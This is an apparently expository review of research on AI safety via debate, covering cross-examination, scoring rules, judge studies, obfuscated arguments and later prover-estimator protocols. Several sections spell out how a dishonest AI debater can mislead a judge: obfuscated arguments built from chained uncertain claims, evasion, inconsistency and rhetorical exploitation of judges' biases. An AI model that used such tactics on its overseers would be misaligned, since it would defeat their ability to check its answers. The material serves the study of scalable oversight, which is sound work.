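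2. Later, the opponent picks the statement and asks the copy a question of up to 200 characters.
3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters, without knowing which objection the debate went on to follow.
4. The opponent can ask several fresh copies, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to quote.
5. The judge sees only what the opponent quotes, so the questioning uses up very little of the judge's time.

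In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks copies of the liar whether "its displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. If they consistently say the ice alone, the honest debater objects that more ice under water need not raise the water level. If they consistently say the ice and the air, the objection is that the air escaped rather than sank. Either meaning exposes the flaw in the liar's argument, and if the copies give different answers, the honest debater quotes the contradiction.

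A debater could also refuse to commit to a claim, for instance by calling the question badly framed. But the debater then couldn't use that claim, because the opponent could quote the refusal. Barnes and colleagues still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team devised two substitutes. One is backtracking, which lets a debater who gets an unexpected answer return to the round containing the disputed statement. The opponent confirms what the statement meant, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a debater who was about to lose could keep going back.

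The other substitute uses teams of two. Suppose Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit his argument, Bob's partner comes in, reads the debate and Bob's notes up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and Alice's team wins if her partner correctly guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this, and a reader of their post pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any debater who is likely to lose has a reason to make a challenge. In the version that Barnes and Christiano describe, the partner simply answers the questions, which encourages debaters to leave clear notes.

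### What cross-examination adds in theory

Cross-examination also expands the class of problems that optimal debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which a computer could confirm every "yes" in exponential time if given the right proof, which may itself be exponentially long. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

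The original game can't go beyond PSPACE because a computer with enough memory for one transcript could find the winner by trying every possible debate in turn. One practical sign of this limit is ambiguity in debates about long computations whose memory at any given step is too large to describe in the transcript. A dishonest debater can claim a false result and describe the halfway point so vaguely that one reading fits the first half and another fits the second. The honest debater then can't tell which half to challenge.

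With cross-examination, the honest debater can question a copy of its opponent saved at the start of the debate, asking about any single bit of the computation's memory at any step. The copy has no information about which half of the computation is in dispute, so it must answer from one fixed account of the whole computation or risk giving contradictory answers. That account serves as an exponentially long proof, of which the judge needs to see only a few bits. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

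However, the game may have no equilibrium. A dishonest debater has to agree with its own saved copies while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move and can't confer in secret. In the ordinary game, a player can avoid being exploited by choosing at random, but in the team version, random choices would often give teammates different moves. Any method they used to match would also reveal their moves to their opponents. Without an equilibrium, the self-play that the 2018 proposal relied on would have no stable strategies to converge to.

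### The rule changes of 2020

By August 2020 the team had a web interface, trained honest debaters and more complicated rules. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes invited people skilled at argument and deception to play the dishonest side. Judges now had five minutes to decide the final round, and the questions included a few probability puzzles as well as physics.

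One change was to ask which of two answers was better, rather than whether each was true or false. "The King of France is bald", for example, is hard to call true or false because France has no king. Comparing answers also lets a debater with partial knowledge answer cautiously and show that its opponent is overconfident. A related rule lets debaters argue about whether the claims in a round, taken together, support the answer. This addresses arguments in which every claim is true but the overall impression is false.

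The team also changed how debaters choose what to argue about next. It had been picking one debater at random to choose, which let a dishonest debater return to the same question indefinitely. Under the new rule, a debater gives up a small part of its score to continue and choose the next topic. If both offer to do so, one is picked at random, and if neither does, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can expect to regain those points by reaching it, while a dishonest debater looking for a flaw that isn't there keeps losing points.

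Probability estimates needed a different kind of scoring. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who asks only whose figure was closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98 times in 100. The team instead scored how strongly the outcome favoured one figure over the other. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points in each of those 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, for a net loss of nearly 9 points over 100 cases. A debater trained to maximise its expected score should therefore state the honest figure.

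Finally, the team screened its judges, because workers hired through the recruitment platform Positly had given poor verdicts. New judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful readers who would still find the physics difficult.

### How well people judge debates

"AI safety via debate" (2018) had raised the possibility that people believe whatever they want to hear, and suggested addressing this by selecting judges or taking majority votes. Two studies from 2026 tested people on debates between language models. Both used short speeches without cross-examination, so their results apply more to the kind of debate that OpenAI's team abandoned in 2019 than to its later rules.

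Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, using jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring (people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first).

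Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a technique. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

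This is good evidence that style can affect a verdict, but the size of the effect is less certain. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacies or the padding, as a trained opponent would have reason to do. The techniques helped whichever side used them, so they made winning a less reliable sign of being right but didn't favour liars in particular.

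Speaking order appeared to matter more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed order, and the truthful side went first in two of the four, so those two stories may have been easier. If order was the cause, having debaters write at the same time would avoid the problem.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports more encouraging results for people. Its 507 participants were divided among several experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

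Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate whom the participants could question, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Comparing the gains somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group started ten points lower, but that group also finished almost nine points higher. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports the 2018 suggestion of using more than one judge. The 65.3% is still far below the 90% that OpenAI's team had aimed for, although the tasks were different.

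Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could add little. The failures still matter because people can't judge every debate in a long training run. Barnes told Filan that a model could learn to imitate human verdicts and then judge most of the debates. The AI judges in this study had no such training, so it is still untested whether that training would also teach a model to correct itself as people do.

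## December 2020: arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported a tactic that none of their rules could stop, which they called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater defends a false answer with a long argument that contains only a few false steps, without knowing which ones. The honest debater can tell that the argument must go wrong somewhere, because its conclusion is false, but can't find the flaw either. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this and thought it might seriously limit both debate and iterated amplification.

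Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. The new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create the problem on purpose.

### The long computation problem

The team had run into an early case in 2019, which Barnes and colleagues called the long computation problem. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, and was sure that without friction it squirts equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and so a longer jet. As the honest debater, Barnes couldn't find the flaw in that argument, and under the team's rules an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing,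 but the rules were supposed to spare judges from weighing two whole arguments against each other.

The prime-counting debate from 2018 fails in a similar way if both debaters know the total for a long range but have only rough estimates for its parts. In the original version, Bob could see which half of the range contained Alice's extra prime. In this version, Alice overstates the total slightly and spreads the excess across both halves. Bob knows the total is wrong, but both halves look plausible, so he has to guess which one to challenge. Each guess leaves about half of the remaining errors behind. If Alice's count contains 8 errors and the range splits 20 times, Bob has roughly 1 chance in 130,000 of ending at one of them.

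### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. The debaters are asked whether it has any. The honest debater runs the test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and makes two claims:

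1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
2. It has no prime factor above $X$.

If only the smaller factor counts, exactly one of these claims is false, and $X$ can be chosen so that each is equally likely to be false. The honest debater can only answer that one of them must be wrong. An honest debater who always knew which one could find the factor by choosing a new $X$ about a thousand times. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step of the honest proof is wrong without being able to say which.

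They didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof, so failing to find a mistake is reassuring only for the proof. They were more worried about arguments without such an obvious difference, and pointed out that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

A second construction works for any false claim $F$. The dishonest debater picks a claim $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$ ("if $A$, then $F$"). Together they imply $F$. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of them is false, but nobody knows which without knowing whether $A$ is true. To defend either claim, call it $P$, the debater picks another uncertain claim $Q$ and asserts

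$$Q \Rightarrow P \quad\text{and}\quad (Q \Rightarrow P) \Rightarrow P$$

If $P$ is true, both of these are true. If $P$ is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on $Q$. Using $B$ to split the first claim and $C$ to split the second gives four claims, of which one is always false:

| If $A$ is | and | the false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| true | $C$ is true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
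| true | $C$ is false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| false | $B$ is true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| false | $B$ is false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |

Each further level doubles the number of claims at the bottom, and exactly one is still false. Ten levels give 1,024 claims, so an honest debater who picks a branch at random at each level has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. Cross-examination doesn't help, because a saved copy of the dishonest debater can't find the flaw either.

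The method for ordinary language is looser. The dishonest debater looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that, if false, it would support the answer. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

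### Why the judge can't tell

Rejecting every argument of this kind would also mean rejecting many honest ones:

| | Obfuscated argument | Long honest argument |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
| The steps | A few are false, and nobody knows which | All are true, but a few errors would ruin the argument |
| What the opponent tells the judge | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it |
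| What the judge finds by checking one step | It is almost always true | It is always true |

The problem also requires that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This can happen because the opponent wouldn't have found it, or because the honest debater knows only from experience that the opponent would have. For example, a physicist may feel that one way of setting up a problem is clean and another will get messy, without being able to justify this to a layperson.

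As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The early branches didn't show which half of an argument contained the mistake, and the two saw no easier way to find it than checking every step.

Honest arguments were not reliably shorter. Two had reached about 30 steps with less than half of each argument written out. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most 4 percentage points (about 100% against 96%). Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

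This was a small team's demonstration, not a controlled trial. The people who wrote the arguments also judged how hard the flaws were to find, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried, Barnes replied "Not systematically". Barnes later thought it plausible that the honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The physics debates are good evidence that the tactic exists, but weak evidence about how often a skilled honest debater would lose to it.

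### What remains of the theory

The results about PSPACE and NEXP assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Nobody expected this of real debaters, but the team had hoped that a model's learned shortcuts would let it find the flaw in an enormous argument and show the judge only the relevant part. Barnes and Christiano now considered this too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA (Merlin-Arthur). These are yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast randomized checker can verify with high probability.

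Debate can then settle no more questions than a checker could by going over both sides' full written arguments. A reader suggested a similar method, in which each debater quotes contradictions or unsupported statements from the other's written argument. Barnes agreed that it would work and said it was close to how they would probably run debate in practice. But it only covers arguments short enough to write down. Debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person to check, provided the arguments were small compared with the computation spent on training, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn them.

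That excludes much of what experts know. A physicist can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer yet be unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson could check. The physicist's own reasoning is short because it uses concepts the layperson doesn't have, and the physicist may trust those concepts because of long experience.

Barnes described the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in iterated amplification as a decomposition containing questions the model can't answer. If a person asks the model whether RSA-2048 has a factor below $X$ and then whether it has one above $X$, the model may answer "no" to both, and the person will combine the answers into a false conclusion. The resulting tree may look just like one that split the problem well and got the right answer. Telling them apart can require unpacking the whole tree, which amplification was supposed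 to avoid.

The team responded by looking for ways to trust what a model has learned from data, as well as what it can prove step by step. One proposal was imitative generalisation, also called learning the prior. Roughly, the system searches for a description of the patterns in its data that people can read and use to make good predictions. People then apply that description to new questions. Barnes discussed it with Filan as a way to supplement debate.

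### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023 to remove the assumption of unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains it using the example of a review of whether caffeine improves students' learning. The plan for the review calls for many human judgements, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. One debater, Alice, writes out every step and predicts each human judgement. The other, Bob, points to one step she got wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the review itself takes, even if the opponent has far more.

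This solves the problem of an honest debater who can't feasibly refute a lie, but only when Alice can write out the entire argument in steps a person can judge. Even if a model reaches its answer by a brief shortcut, the human-readable argument may be as long as the model's training data. Letting Alice expand only the disputed parts would avoid writing it all out, but she could then obfuscate again by splitting an easy question into hard ones.

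One possible remedy was for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. But he must invent a question whose answer he secretly knows, and for some puzzles built from cryptographic functions, inventing one is as hard as solving one. A reader also objected that Alice could simply say she didn't know. The reply conceded that nobody knew how to specify how similar the two questions must be for that answer to count against her.

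### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice scores if she correctly predicts that Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim was too high or too low compared with what his new estimates imply. She loses points if she gets the direction wrong.
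4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with that one.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates as the standard.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so she gains very little. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to a software change that puts everything into one giant function. A reviewer may be unable to point to the bugs but can still say that there are probably some.

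An honest Alice wins because a lying Bob eventually gets caught. He either keeps lying until the human judgement at the end or switches to the truth earlier and contradicts his previous estimate. The rewards grow each round, so what Alice gains when Bob is caught outweighs anything she lost before.

For this to work, her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

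$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some modest number $\rho$. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the conclusion is that most do. Overturning it requires a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, which gives $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all 99 of its steps to be true, a single error overturns it and $\rho$ is 99. Bob could then be completely wrong about the conclusion while being only about 1% off on each step, and the consistency check would hardly notice.

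Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice has a positive expected score against any Bob if her argument is stable and made of subclaims she can answer. They also prove that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average score low and needs only moderately more computation than she does, as long as each claim splits into few subclaims. The second result holds even for unstable arguments. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability.

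The protocol therefore addresses the danger that a judge accepts an obfuscated lie, but its rules also reject true conclusions that have only fragile arguments behind them. The proof's procedure for constructing the right Bob requires the true answers at every step, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

### Barnes's doubts

In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work of Brown-Cohen and Irving but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The 2020 question was how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones. Barnes argued that avoiding false conclusions was easier, since a judge can always ignore any argument that might be obfuscated. Requiring stability also excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the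 original examples.

Barnes still saw hope that obfuscation might be rare in practice, or that most of what debaters know might be supported by a compact and stable argument. Otherwise, a protocol would have to detect when the debaters understand a subject well enough to know where to look for a flaw. The proof about RSA-2048 is one such case, because a mathematician can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right.

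Irving agreed, and said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate safety case, questioned Barnes's assessment because he expected the guarantee against false conclusions to be new to most people who knew about obfuscation. But he wanted to know how often stable arguments exist. He suggested debates about whether a textbook proves one theorem using another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which is more natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

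Brown-Cohen and Irving have a partial answer. Stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, because the conclusion can then rest on the majority of them even if some are wrong. But someone has to establish that the evidence is independent, and they leave open whether a human judge could. Irving added that Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to use flaws he can't anticipate.

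Barnes's main point still holds after this exchange. The protocol gives a dishonest debater less reason to obfuscate, which matters for training, but the hard cases from 2020 were long, fragile, honest arguments, and these still lose under the protocol.

### A failed training run

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models under the prover-estimator rules. Two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model debated answers to questions about long passages, and a stronger model stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims and trained the prover by reinforcement learning.

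Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

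Guan and Hou say the failure does not refute the protocol, but they attribute it to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. The evidence for that mismatch is weak. The prover barely changed from its starting point, so the run shows little about what a prover that did learn would do. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, the debates were shallow, and nobody measured obfuscation. The experiment is evidence about whether small models can learn the game at all, but it does not test the 2020 problem.

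### A limit on what better rules can do

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposes simpler rules for the same class of stable arguments. Alice gives her subclaims and says which are true. If the conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, Bob shows this and she loses. Otherwise he picks one at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false or even estimate how likely each one is to be false.

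If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$ in each round, so over $d$ rounds he catches her with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With 99 studies per claim, $\rho = 4$ and five rounds, his chance is at least 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand debates would very probably expose her. Checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 protocol guaranteed good results only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

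The saving disappears for fragile arguments. In the logic construction, each claim needs both of its two subclaims, so $\rho$ is 2 and ten rounds again give 1 in 1,024, no better than guessing. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that any protocol that can only ask human judges questions and see their answers needs on the order of $\rho^d$ judgements.

This makes the 2020 worry precise by showing that, under those conditions, no set of rules, however clever, can efficiently check a long, fragile argument. But the proof assumes Bob has no insight of his own into which subclaims are false, so it doesn't rule out Barnes's second hope, a protocol that uses what the debaters understand about the subject. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* leaves open whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could overcome this limit.
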